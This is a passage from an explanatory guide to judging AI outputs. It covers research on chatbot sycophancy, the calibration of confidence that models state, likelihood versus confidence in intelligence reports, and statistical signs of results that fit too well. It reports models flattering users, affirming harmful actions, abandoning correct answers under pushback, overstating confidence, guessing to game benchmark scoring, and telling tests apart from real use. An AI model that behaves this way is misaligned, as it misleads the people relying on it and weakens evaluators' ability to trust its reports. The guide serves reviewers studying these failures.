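| Disconfirming | Even numbers that broke the participant's hypothesis | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | No instructions on sequences, but instructions to praise the participant's thinking | 11.8% |
| Confirming | Even numbers that fitted the participant's hypothesis | 8.4% |
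| Default | No instructions on sequences beyond running the task | 5.9% |

People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as those with the default chatbot, or roughly thirty people compared with six in groups of about a hundred each.

Average confidence rose by 5.4 points with the default chatbot and 9.5 with the confirming one, but fell by 20.6 points with the disconfirming chatbot and 56.8 with random sequences. The default group became slightly more confident even though about 94% of them ended with the wrong rule. About 70% of the random group also never found the rule, but they had become less sure of their guesses.

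The fivefold difference is unlikely to be due to chance, though the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance. They could build a list of fair examples because they knew the rule, which nobody can do for a question whose answer is still unknown. An analyst can more easily ask for evidence against a hypothesis, which is closer to the disconfirming version. That version beat the default by 14.1% to 5.9%, a difference that only just passed a one-sided statistical test.

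Random examples worked better than deliberate counterexamples, perhaps because a random sequence rules out several wrong ideas at once. A deliberate counterexample such as 2-8-14 rules out "goes up by two" but may lead people straight to "goes up by equal steps".

In the random group, 16.1% of people dropped out without giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of the confirming group. People who were stuck may have been more likely to leave, which would make the random version look more effective than it was. But even if everyone who left had failed, about a quarter of the random group would have found the rule, so drop-out can't explain most of the gap between the groups.

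Batista and Griffiths conclude that the default chatbot behaved indistinguishably from the one they had told to confirm people's guesses. The two match fairly closely on confidence. But the researchers counted the discovery rates as equivalent if they differed by less than 11.9 percentage points, which is about twice the default chatbot's rate, so that test shows only that the rates are not very far apart.

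Users of the agreeable chatbot did no worse than users of the default chatbot, despite its praise. The harm seems to have come from the choice of examples, as the model predicts, so a reviewer who looks only for flattery would probably miss it.

The task took about five minutes, paid $1.10 and didn't involve anything the participants cared about. Batista and Griffiths point out that people may hold political or social beliefs more firmly, which would make those beliefs harder to shift, but that chatbots may also be more agreeable on those subjects.

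### How often AI systems side with the user

Estimates of how common sycophancy is vary a lot, partly because researchers count different behaviours. Batista and Griffiths cite Fanous and colleagues, who found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of cases across medical and mathematical questions. In 14.7% of cases, a model dropped a correct answer for a wrong one after the user disagreed. They also cite Wang and colleagues, who added remarks such as "I believe the answer is X" to questions, where X was wrong. Models agreed with the wrong belief 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1% across seven model families.

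These tests need questions with a known answer. To study advice, in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often 11 AI models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. They used 3,027 general requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as lying about when one sent a document.

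Their main result is that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The 49% seems to mean percentage points, because it is the average of the figures for the three collections (48, 51 and 47). On the general requests, humans endorsed 39% of actions, so a gap of 48 points would put the models at about 87%. On the Reddit posts, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

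The 47% figure for harmful actions excludes responses that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the action. For the median model, only 1,432 of the responses to the 6,560 statements counted, so explicit endorsements made up roughly a tenth of all its responses. But the excluded responses were not necessarily neutral. In the 2025 preprint of the paper, Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I think X. What should I do?" A model that only offers suggestions has implicitly accepted X. Much the same happens when a user asks a model to list evidence for a hypothesis.

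Batista and Griffiths list several possible reasons for this behaviour. A model may treat a stated hypothesis as a request to verify it. Companies also train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, and people tend to rate an answer higher when it agrees with them. These causes can operate together, and the experiment did not separate them.

### Asking instead of telling

How a user phrases a request makes a large difference. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, used 40 debatable yes/no questions on hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, and rewrote each one in ten other ways, for a total of 440 prompts. "Is al dente pasta preferable to soft pasta?" could become a plain statement, a belief ("I believe that...") or a conviction ("I am convinced that..."). Some versions took the opposite side,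 and some attributed the view to "the user" instead of "I".

The researchers gave the prompts to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had two of these models score every answer for sycophancy from 0 to 15. Questions drew almost no sycophancy. Statements, beliefs and convictions together scored 24 percentage points higher. In their statistical model, where higher values mean more sycophancy, questions were at −2.93, statements at −0.14, beliefs at 0.72 and convictions at 0.82. Most of the increase came from asserting the claim instead of asking about it, and "I am convinced" added little to "I believe". Writing in the first person also raised the score somewhat.

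The researchers then tested remedies on prompts that were not questions:

| Remedy | Estimated sycophancy (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.13 |
| Instruction not to be sycophantic | 0.51 |
| Same model rewords the prompt as a question, then answers | 0.16 |
| Separate model rewords the prompt as a question | −0.55 |

In a study summarized by the UK AI Security Institute, rewording the prompt reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic. In its summary, the institute advises users to ask "Is X true?" instead of writing that they believe X.

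Rewording a statement as a question is easy and probably worth doing, but it does not entirely prevent an AI tool from reinforcing what the user already believes. A question can still presuppose its answer, as in "Which of these boats work for naval intelligence?", and the study did not test such questions. The prompts were also synthetic, had no clearly correct answer and received a single reply each, so the results don't show whether rewording makes factual answers more accurate. The two scoring models disagreed considerably about how sycophantic answers were overall, but both scored every type of prompt, so this matters less for the comparison between wordings. Most of the sycophancy was mild, with a median score of 1.

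The role that a prompt gives the model can matter even more. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found that a model agreed with the user 93% of the time when the prompt cast it as a casual friend, 5% under a neutral prompt, and 2% when the prompt asked for an expert's honest assessment. The 93% is not a general rate, because these were topics on which the model was sycophantic in the casual setting. But the drop shows that a reviewer needs the whole prompt, including any standing instructions that the user never sees.

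The Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about Project Maven, says the US military knows AI is susceptible to sycophancy but does "not yet have sufficient fixes", according to GZERO Media's *Inside the Pentagon's AI war machine*.

### What agreement does to people

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged their side to be wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their actions. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. One version of the chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial systems do, and the other disapproved.

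Participants who received agreement rated themselves as more in the right, by about 62% and 43% in the imagined disputes and 25% in the live chats. They were also less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. In letters to the other person, 50% of them apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who received criticism.

The experiments behind these numbers compared agreement with disapproval and had no neutral group, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people less sure of themselves. Cheng and colleagues explain that a neutral group is hard to create because people often took supposedly neutral replies as approval. In the live chats, nobody established who had been at fault, so a participant who became more confident was not necessarily wrong.

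The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. Like the summary that drops the exceptions, a reply can leave out the other side of a quarrel without containing anything false. The researchers did not test whether this omission caused the change in people's judgement.

Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted their source more, and were about 13% more willing to return to it. They often described the sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair", and agreement had a stronger effect on people who saw its source as more objective. An analyst's report that a tool gave a balanced answer is therefore poor evidence that the answer was balanced.

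Labelling the advice as AI-written did not help either. Participants trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but the reply influenced their judgement just as much. Using a neutral tone instead of a warm, human one made no significant difference to that influence, so asking a tool to write more drily would probably not protect its users.

### Following advice that fits a stereotype

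Users can also reinforce their existing beliefs by choosing which of a tool's outputs to believe. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc studied this in public-sector decisions. They gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher, and told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. They found no evidence of automation bias.

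A second study also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, a pattern the researchers call selective adherence. Whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert made no significant difference.

Whether officials behave this way is less clear. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the design with Dutch civil servants and did not find the pattern. That study followed a national scandal over discriminatory checks on childcare benefits, which may have made the civil servants unusually wary.

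Selective adherence can produce unequal results even when the tool treats groups equally. Suppose an algorithm wrongly predicts poor performance for 100 minority teachers and 100 others. If officials follow 60% of the wrong predictions about the first group and 40% of those about the second, they will wrongly mark down 60 minority teachers and 40 others. An audit of the algorithm would find equal numbers of errors in both groups. To find the difference, a reviewer would need to record which predictions the officials followed and which they rejected.

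## Testing the confidence an AI system states

Even a neutral question can get an answer that sounds more certain than it should. Many AI systems will also state their confidence as a number if asked, such as "I am 90% confident". A reviewer can test these numbers using earlier answers that someone has since confirmed or refuted. What the test shows depends partly on where the number came from.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

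The easiest way to get a confidence figure is to ask the model how likely its answer is to be right. This works with any chatbot, and the replies often give some idea of which answers are more reliable. But the model generates the figure as text, so answers it rates at 90% are not necessarily right 90% of the time.

Confidence can also be measured from the probabilities inside the model. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and choosing among them. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) turned these probabilities into confidence figures. For multiple-choice questions, they took the probabilities of the letters A to D and rescaled them to add up to 1. For trivia questions, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and compared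 the probabilities of those two words. The extra step helps because an open answer can be worded in several ways. If a model divides its probability between "USSR" and "Soviet Union", its confidence can appear low even though the two mean the same thing.

Steyvers and colleagues cite research in which token probabilities were more accurate than the confidence models expressed in words. But many chatbots don't show these probabilities to users, and later training can distort them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's 2023 results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The probabilities matched accuracy well after the model's initial training on text, but less well after reinforcement learning, in which developers adjust a model by rewarding preferred answers. A token probability also depends on the prompt, so if the prompt contains a forged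 manifest, the model may assign a very high probability to the cargo the forgery lists.

A user without access to token probabilities can ask the same question several times and treat disagreement among the answers as a warning. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

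Agreement between repeated answers is weaker evidence, because a model can repeat the same mistake. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated their tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o five times, and fewer than 2% of the answers changed in any round. GPT-3.5 had answered only 35% of the questions correctly, so most of the answers it repeated were wrong.

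Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions and gives the same answer five times. If the five runs made independent errors, the odds that the answer is right would be (0.6 / 0.4)^5, or about 7.6 to 1, which is a probability of 88%. If every run simply reproduces the first, the probability is still 60%. Real runs of one model are probably much closer to the second case, especially if its settings make it choose the most probable token every time. (Agreement between different models has a related weakness, which the next section covers.)

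### Measuring calibration

The calibration gap is the average stated confidence minus the share of answers that are correct. In an invented example, an AI system identifies the cargo of 100 ships and states 90% confidence each time. Inspectors later find that 70 answers were correct, so the gap is 20 percentage points.

Luck could explain some of this gap, because 100 answers is a fairly small sample. An approximate 95% interval for the system's accuracy is

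0.70 ± 1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 100) ≈ 0.70 ± 0.09

or about 61% to 79%. This excludes 90%, so the system is almost certainly overconfident on questions like these. Ten answers would not have been enough to show that, because a system that really is right 90% of the time will get seven or fewer out of ten about 7% of the time.

The formula also assumes that the answers are independent. If all 30 errors came from one outdated shipping register, the reviewer has learned mostly about that register, and much less about how reliable the system's stated confidence is on other questions.

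The Brier score judges each answer separately. It counts a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, subtracts that number from the stated probability, squares the difference, and averages the results. Zero is a perfect score. For the 100 ships, the scores are:

stating 90%: 0.70 × (0.90 − 1)² + 0.30 × (0.90 − 0)² = 0.007 + 0.243 = 0.25

stating 70%: 0.70 × (0.70 − 1)² + 0.30 × (0.70 − 0)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21

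The 30 confident mistakes account for nearly all of the 0.25 score. By this measure, the 90% figures were no better than stating 50% for every answer, which would also have scored 0.25 without indicating whether any answer was likely to be right.

If a system states the same probability p every time and a share a of its answers is correct, its Brier score is

a(1 − a) + (p − a)²

The second term is the square of the calibration gap, here 0.04. It is zero only when p equals a, so exaggerating cannot improve a system's expected score.

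When stated confidence varies, the errors can cancel out. Suppose the system states 90% for 50 answers and 50% for the other 50, and gets 35 right in each group. Average confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so the calibration gap is zero, although both figures were off by 20 points. Expected calibration error (ECE) avoids this problem by sorting the answers into bins by stated confidence and averaging the size of the gap in each bin:

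ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |confidence_b − accuracy_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and N is the total number. The ECE in this case is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 20, or 20 points.

A system can have an ECE of zero and still not help a reviewer decide which answers to check. If it states 70% confidence for all 100 answers and gets 70 right, it is perfectly calibrated, but the reviewer can't use its confidence to find the 30 wrong answers. A second system might state 90% for 50 answers and get 45 right, then state 50% for the other 50 and get 25 right. Its ECE is also zero, but its Brier score is better (0.17 instead of 0.21), and 25 of its 30 errors are among the answers it rated at 50%.

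Researchers often use the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well a system's stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

### How overconfident language models have been

In a May 2025 paper, Sun and colleagues measured the gap for five models. They took facts from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia, and used logical rules to combine them into new yes-or-no questions, which the models were therefore unlikely to have seen in training. Each model answered about 10,000 questions and stated its confidence.

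| Model | Correct answers | Average stated confidence | Reported gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 94% | 59 |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 94% | 30 |
| o1 | 73% | 95% | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 86% | 23 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61% | 94% | 33 |

Four of the models had almost the same average confidence, although their accuracy ranged from 35% to 73%, so a reviewer could not have used average confidence to tell the more accurate models from the less accurate ones.

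Within each model, lower stated confidence went with lower accuracy, but accuracy usually fell much faster. According to the researchers' statistical model, GPT-4o was right about 80% of the time when it stated 100% confidence, and its accuracy fell by about 26 points for each 10-point drop in confidence. That implies an accuracy of about 54% at a stated 90%, compared with about 58% for o1. These are averages from a fitted line, and stated confidence explained only about 7% of the variation in whether an answer was right.

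People answering some of the same questions were right 66% of the time and estimated 70%, a gap of only 4 points. They were also overconfident when completely certain, and got 81% of those answers right. But they stated 50% confidence for nearly 35% of their answers, and were right on 54% of those. Much of their advantage may have come from admitting when they were guessing.

Sun and colleagues suggest that a model cannot detect what is missing from its training data. That is a plausible explanation for the difference, but their experiment did not test it directly.

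All five models date from 2022 to 2024, and their developers have since released more capable ones, so the table doesn't describe the systems most people use in late 2026. A model that gets more of these questions right will have a smaller gap even if it still states 95% every time, so a smaller gap doesn't show that the model will state a lower figure when the questions get harder. A reviewer needs new measurements for the model in use, on questions as close as possible to the real task.

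### Why scoring rules reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, argue that the benchmarks developers use to compare models encourage the models to guess. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade this way. The tenth can give partial credit for admitting uncertainty, but may still score it below a fair answer that contains a falsehood.

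In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, two models can each answer 60 correctly and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. One model answers "I don't know" to those 40 and scores 60. The other guesses on all 40 and scores about 70, with about 30 wrong answers. A developer who picks the model with the higher score will choose the one that makes more errors.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

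p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, each error costs 3 points. (The paper prints 2 at this point, but its own formula gives 3.) The cautious model in the example still scores 60, while the guesser now scores 60 + 10 − 90, or −20.

This explains why a model might answer when it should decline. It doesn't fully explain why a model states 90% confidence instead of 70%, because a benchmark that marks only the answer gives the same score either way. Human ratings may explain more of that difference. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people who rate answers for training often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones, so models learn to sound confident.

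### What readers infer from an explanation

Even if a model's internal probabilities are fairly well calibrated, readers may be overconfident in its answers because they see only its text. Steyvers and colleagues asked 301 people to read models' answers and explanations and estimate how likely each answer was to be right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o.

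When readers saw the models' ordinary explanations, they could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. The readers' AUC was between 0.59 and 0.60, while the models' token probabilities reached 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions. Readers' calibration error was also much larger than the models'. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference a "calibration gap", which differs from the gap between stated confidence and accuracy defined above.

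Some of the readers' overconfidence may be due to the choice of questions. The researchers included many that the models were unsure about, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. People who were used to more reliable answers would have guessed too high. But this can't explain why the token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones so much better than the readers did.

For 179 of the participants, the researchers varied the length of the explanation and how certain it sounded. Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words and short ones 24 to 34, while the briefest replies gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Participants were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at judging whether the answers were correct. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the briefest replies, a difference that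 could be due to chance.

Most participants lacked specialist knowledge of the subjects, and an expert might learn more from a long explanation by checking its steps. To test whether they are learning from it, a reviewer can write down how likely the answer is to be correct before reading the explanation, then raise that estimate only if the explanation contains a specific reason they have checked.

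The wording also affected readers' confidence, which was lowest after "I am not sure", higher after "I am somewhat sure" and highest after "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues then analysed only the responses in which the wording matched the model's token probability, and found that readers were better calibrated and better at spotting wrong answers. Because this analysis reused existing responses, it is weaker evidence than a separate trial would be. Matching the wording to the probability also did not make readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate, presumably because readers who spotted a doubtful answer still might not know the right one.

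Showing readers a model's inflated confidence can make them more overconfident. In another experiment by Sun and colleagues, people answered a question, saw the answer from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1, and could then revise their own. Seeing the model's answer made people 5.6 to 7 points more accurate, but their confidence rose by more. Their overconfidence grew by 4.2 points when they saw only the answer and by 7.6 points when they also saw the model's stated confidence. Adding the stated confidence did not significantly improve their accuracy.

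The harm was greatest when the model stated a confidence between 80% and 90%. Seeing those answers did not make people more accurate, but it raised their overconfidence by about 13 points when the stated confidence was not shown and 16 when it was. For these models, 85% signaled serious doubt, but a reader who didn't know their record would naturally find it reassuring.

### Likelihood and confidence in Directive 203

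In US intelligence reports, "confidence" has another meaning. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets rules for their analysis in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). The U.S. Intelligence Community website lists the standards as approved again in June 2023.

The directive uses likelihood to mean the probability of an event or development, and gives seven standard terms with ranges, such as "likely" for 55–80% and "very likely" for 80–95%. Confidence refers to the basis for the judgement, including the logic, the amount and quality of source material, and the analyst's understanding of the topic. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

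An invented example shows why both matter. One analyst knows of 10 ships that followed a certain route, and 7 were smuggling. Another has records of 1,000 such ships, and 700 were smuggling. Both analysts would put the likelihood that the next ship is smuggling at 70%. But if the next three ships are innocent, the first analyst's figure falls to 54%, while the second's stays at almost 70%. A commander who could wait a day for more information would have much more reason to do so in the first case.

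People often confuse likelihood with confidence. A National Intelligence University paper, written in 2019 and released in 2024, attributes this partly to the directive, which did not define high, moderate and low confidence. Agencies used different criteria, and most reports seemed to default to "moderate". The paper also points out that likelihood and confidence are not independent. Its example is a report that says one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow, then expresses low confidence in that judgement. This makes little sense, because weak evidence can't justify near certainty.

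An AI summary can merge likelihood and confidence even when the original report kept them apart. Suppose a report reads: "The ship is probably carrying centrifuge parts. We have low confidence in this judgement because it rests on one intercepted call." An AI system asked for a one-sentence summary might write, "Analysts are fairly confident that the ship is carrying centrifuge parts." This sentence reads well, but it drops the likelihood, raises the confidence level and leaves out the single call. The system could also err in the other direction by turning "low confidence" into "unlikely". A reviewer can check for both mistakes by marking every likelihood term and confidence level in the original and looking for each one in the summary.

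The same confusion can arise when a chatbot states that it is "90% confident" in an answer. That figure is the probability that the answer is right, which is closer to what the directive calls likelihood. An analyst who reported it as "high confidence" would be vouching for sources that perhaps nobody had examined. Calibration tests can show whether answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time, but not whether the sources were good.

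### Rare, secret and unresolved questions

All of these measures need questions with known answers, but reviewers often have to judge answers to questions that are rare, secret or still unresolved. Kalai and colleagues point out that language models often make errors on prompts that differ substantially from their training data. They also show that models can get rare facts wrong even when the training data contains no mistakes. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, a model that has had only its initial training should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. Later training can change that rate, but a good record on famous people's birthdays would still be weak evidence of accuracy on those of obscure people.

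Questions about secret matters are harder still, because the relevant records are probably missing from the training data and few people can mark the answers. The test itself may also affect the result. In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. They worry that dangerous abilities could go unnoticed, but a model that can tell the difference might also state its confidence differently in a test.

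Unresolved questions can make a system look better calibrated than it is. Suppose a system states 90% confidence in each of 100 answers, and after a year investigators have settled 60 of them and found 54 right. The system looks perfectly calibrated, but the easiest cases may have been settled first. If only half of the other 40 answers are right, the system's overall accuracy is 74%, and a reviewer who relied on its record to accept one of those 40 would assume a 90% chance that the answer was right when the chance was 50%.

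## Testing results that look too clean or fit expectations

Calibration tests need a long record of checked answers. A reviewer without one can still learn something from how tidy a result is. Measurements vary and people make mistakes, so most real results contain some disagreement. A result with much less disagreement than usual may be tidy because of a fault.

### A classifier that matches all 200 labels

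In an invented example, a developer tests a classifier on 200 messages that staff have already labelled "relevant" or "irrelevant". The classifier agrees with every label, and the developer reports 100% accuracy. But earlier audits found that staff get about 3% of such labels wrong. Around six of the 200 labels should be wrong, and an accurate classifier should disagree with them.

If the classifier makes no mistakes and works independently of the labels, it can match all 200 only when the sample happens to contain no wrong labels. The chance of that is

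0.97^200 ≈ 0.00226

or about 0.2%. A more realistic classifier, right 95% of the time, would agree with a label when both are right or both are wrong. That has a probability of 0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.03, or 0.923, and the chance of 200 agreements in a row is about one in nine million.

The labels may instead have leaked into the system. The developer may have trained it on the same messages, for instance, or left each label in a file name that the system can read. Suppose that 1% of such tests have a leak, and that a leak always produces perfect agreement. Even compared with a flawless classifier, the posterior odds of a leak are

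(0.01 / 0.99) × (1 / 0.00226) ≈ 4.5

which is a probability of about 82%. Other faults would look the same. Staff may have seen the classifier's output before they labelled the messages, or somebody may have dropped the messages on which the two disagreed because they seemed "unclear".

This reasoning depends on a reliable estimate of the normal error rate. If two people had double-checked these labels and only 0.3% were wrong, a flawless classifier would match all 200 about 55% of the time. Test size also matters. With a 3% error rate and only 20 labels, a flawless classifier would have a 54% chance of a perfect score, so that result would be no reason for suspicion.

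The reviewer can ask an expert to relabel the 200 messages without seeing the old labels or the classifier's output. If the expert finds six wrong labels and the classifier repeated all six mistakes, accuracy can't explain why it matched the old labels. A leak could explain it, but the classifier may instead have learned the staff's habits from other messages. If staff always mark weather reports as irrelevant, a classifier trained on their work will probably do so too.

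### Fisher's test of Mendel's peas

The statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher tested a famous set of data for excessive fit in 1936. Gregor Mendel, a monk in Moravia, had crossed varieties of garden pea and reported in 1865 that their offspring followed simple ratios, such as three round seeds to one wrinkled seed. His experiments became the foundation of genetics. Fisher (1936), in *Has Mendel's Work Been Rediscovered?*, compared the counts with those ratios using the chi-square statistic:

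χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

If the data are genuine and the theory is correct, χ² on average equals the number of degrees of freedom, which is the number of counts that could have varied independently. Researchers usually look for large values, which mean the theory fits badly, but Fisher also paid attention to small ones.

In one experiment, Mendel counted 5,474 round seeds among 7,324, where the theory predicts 5,493. The χ² is about 0.26 with one degree of freedom. Chance alone gives a fit at least this close about four times in ten, so the result is unremarkable. The total across all his experiments is what raises suspicion. *Blind Analyses*, a lecture for physicists (Oser, 2010), gives a total χ² of 41.6 with 84 degrees of freedom and puts the chance of so good a fit at less than 7 in 100,000. According to slides from the University of Washington, the statistician A. W.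 F. Edwards later also criticized the individual comparisons for containing too few large deviations.

More tellingly, some of Mendel's data fitted a prediction that was slightly wrong. His theory predicted that among plants with a dominant trait, such as coloured flowers, there would be two hybrids for every pure plant. To tell them apart, he grew ten offspring from each plant and counted the parent as pure if all ten showed the trait. But each offspring of a hybrid has a 75% chance of showing it, so his method would have miscounted about 5.6% of hybrids (0.75^10) as pure.

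Mendel should therefore have counted about 222 of the 600 plants as pure instead of 200, but he reported 201. Fisher calculated that a deviation this convenient would occur by chance once in 29 trials. The same thing happened in another experiment, with 473 plants, and Fisher put the odds of the combined deviation in the two sets of results at one in 444. Mendel did not say how many offspring he grew from each plant in the later experiment. If he grew fifteen instead of ten, most of the discrepancy would disappear.

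Fisher concluded that someone had falsified the data of most, if not all, of the experiments. He suggested that an assistant "who knew too well what was expected" might have deceived Mendel. He also considered a more innocent cause, that someone sorting misshapen or discoloured seeds might have decided doubtful cases in the theory's favour. But that could not explain the results from classifying whole plants.

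The zoologist W. F. R. Weldon noticed the problem before Fisher did. *Mendel the fraud?* (Radick, 2022) recounts that Weldon calculated in 1901 that the simpler crosses fitted expectation improbably well, and wrote to a colleague that Mendel was "either a black liar, or a wonderful man". The problem became a public controversy only in the 1960s and 1970s, which Radick attributes to an anniversary, the Cold War and a new mistrust of science.

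Geneticists have proposed several explanations that do not involve fraud. Sewall Wright favoured unconscious bias. Jaroslav Kříženecký thought Mendel stopped counting peas once his expected ratios appeared, which would improve the fit without invented data. George Beadle and Alfred Sturtevant looked for a quirk in how peas make pollen, but found that it would explain only the direction of the bias, not its size. In 2020, the pea geneticist Noel Ellis and his colleagues defended Mendel's paper as "exemplary" in how it presented and interpreted the numbers, and hoped to have ended the doubts.

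Mendel's 3:1 ratio has held up in many later experiments, whether or not his counts were altered. A fit that is too good is evidence about how somebody produced the data, but it doesn't show that the conclusion is false. Weldon guessed that Mendel had "cooked his figures" but was "substantially right", at least for some varieties of pea.

### Why 50 unanimous readings can be weaker than five

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) showed that when an instrument might be broken, additional readings that all agree can lower the probability that the claim they support is true.

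In an invented example, an AI system examines photographs of a warehouse taken on different days and answers "yes" or "no" to whether missiles are stored there. The prior odds are even. A working system answers "yes" to 90% of the photographs if missiles are stored there and 20% if they are not. There is also a 1% chance that the system is stuck and answers "yes" to every photograph.

If the claim is true, n unanimous answers can come from a working system, with probability 0.99 × 0.9^n, or from a stuck one, with probability 0.01. If the claim is false, the working system's term becomes 0.99 × 0.2^n and the stuck system's stays the same. The even prior odds cancel, so Bayes' rule gives

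P(true | n yes) = (0.99 × 0.9^n + 0.01) / (0.99 × 0.9^n + 0.99 × 0.2^n + 0.02)

| Unanimous "yes" answers | Probability of the claim if the system cannot get stuck | Probability of the claim with a 1% chance that it is stuck | Probability that it is stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 81% | 2% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 98% | 3% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 93% | 14% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 60% | 80% |

The first few "yes" answers make the claim more likely because a false claim would probably have produced a "no" by then. After five, there is little chance that the system is working and the claim is false, so further answers mostly raise the chance that the system is stuck. A working system would give 50 straight "yes" answers only about 0.5% of the time even if the missiles are there, while a stuck system would always give them, so its answers contain no information about the warehouse.

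A few "no" answers would make the evidence stronger. If the system answered "yes" to 18 photographs and "no" to two, it could not be stuck in this way, and the 18 positive answers would leave almost no doubt about the missiles.

Gunn and colleagues applied the same reasoning to police line-ups. They used experiments in which witnesses failed to pick out the real culprit 48% of the time, and estimated that an innocent suspect had about a 13% chance of being chosen. They assumed that 1% of line-ups were so biased that 90% of witnesses would pick the suspect, whether or not the suspect was guilty. With even prior odds, confidence in the suspect's guilt peaked after three unanimous witnesses and never reached 95%. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 was biased, ten unanimous witnesses were weaker evidence than three.

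They also found some sense in an old rule of Jewish law. The Sanhedrin, a court that tried most capital cases with 23 judges, had to acquit a defendant whom all the judges found guilty. The Talmud's own explanation concerns postponing the sentence to look for new points in the defendant's favour. But unanimity among 23 judges could also be a sign of biased proceedings. (Judges talk to one another, so Gunn and colleagues don't claim that their exact figures fit a real court.)

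In the warehouse example, the probability falls back towards its initial 50% but never below it, so unanimity does not become evidence against the claim. The probability falls only if a working system makes occasional mistakes. If a working system always answered "yes" when the missiles were there, the probability would level off at about 99% however many photographs it examined. And if the stuck system were still slightly more likely to answer "yes" to a true claim, enough readings would eventually raise the probability again.

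For high-stakes decisions, Gunn and colleagues recommend an upper threshold as well as a lower one, so that an implausibly unanimous result triggers an inspection of the system instead of automatic acceptance. Setting either threshold requires an estimate of how often the system fails. The 1% here is invented, and for real systems the failure rate is often the hardest number to find.

### Agreement among several models

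A reviewer may hope to avoid a broken instrument by asking several AI models. That works only as far as their errors are independent. For numerical estimates, a standard formula gives the effective number of independent sources:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of sources and r is the correlation between the errors of any two. If each estimate has an error variance of s², the average of n independent estimates has a variance of s²/n. Correlation multiplies this by 1 + (n − 1)r. Setting the result equal to s²/n_eff, the variance for n_eff independent estimates, and solving for n_eff gives the formula.

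Five sources with a correlation of r = 0.6 count as 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5, independent sources. Adding more hardly helps, because the effective number can't exceed 1/r, so even a hundred count as fewer than 1.7.

The formula assumes that the estimates have equally large errors and that every pair has the same correlation. It also covers only random errors around the truth. If five models rely on the same outdated shipping register, their average will be as outdated as the register, and even an effective number of 1.5 is too high. For yes-or-no answers, the effective number is only a rough guide to how much weight agreement deserves.

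*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes. On 14,042 four-choice questions answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. On a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten-choice questions, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

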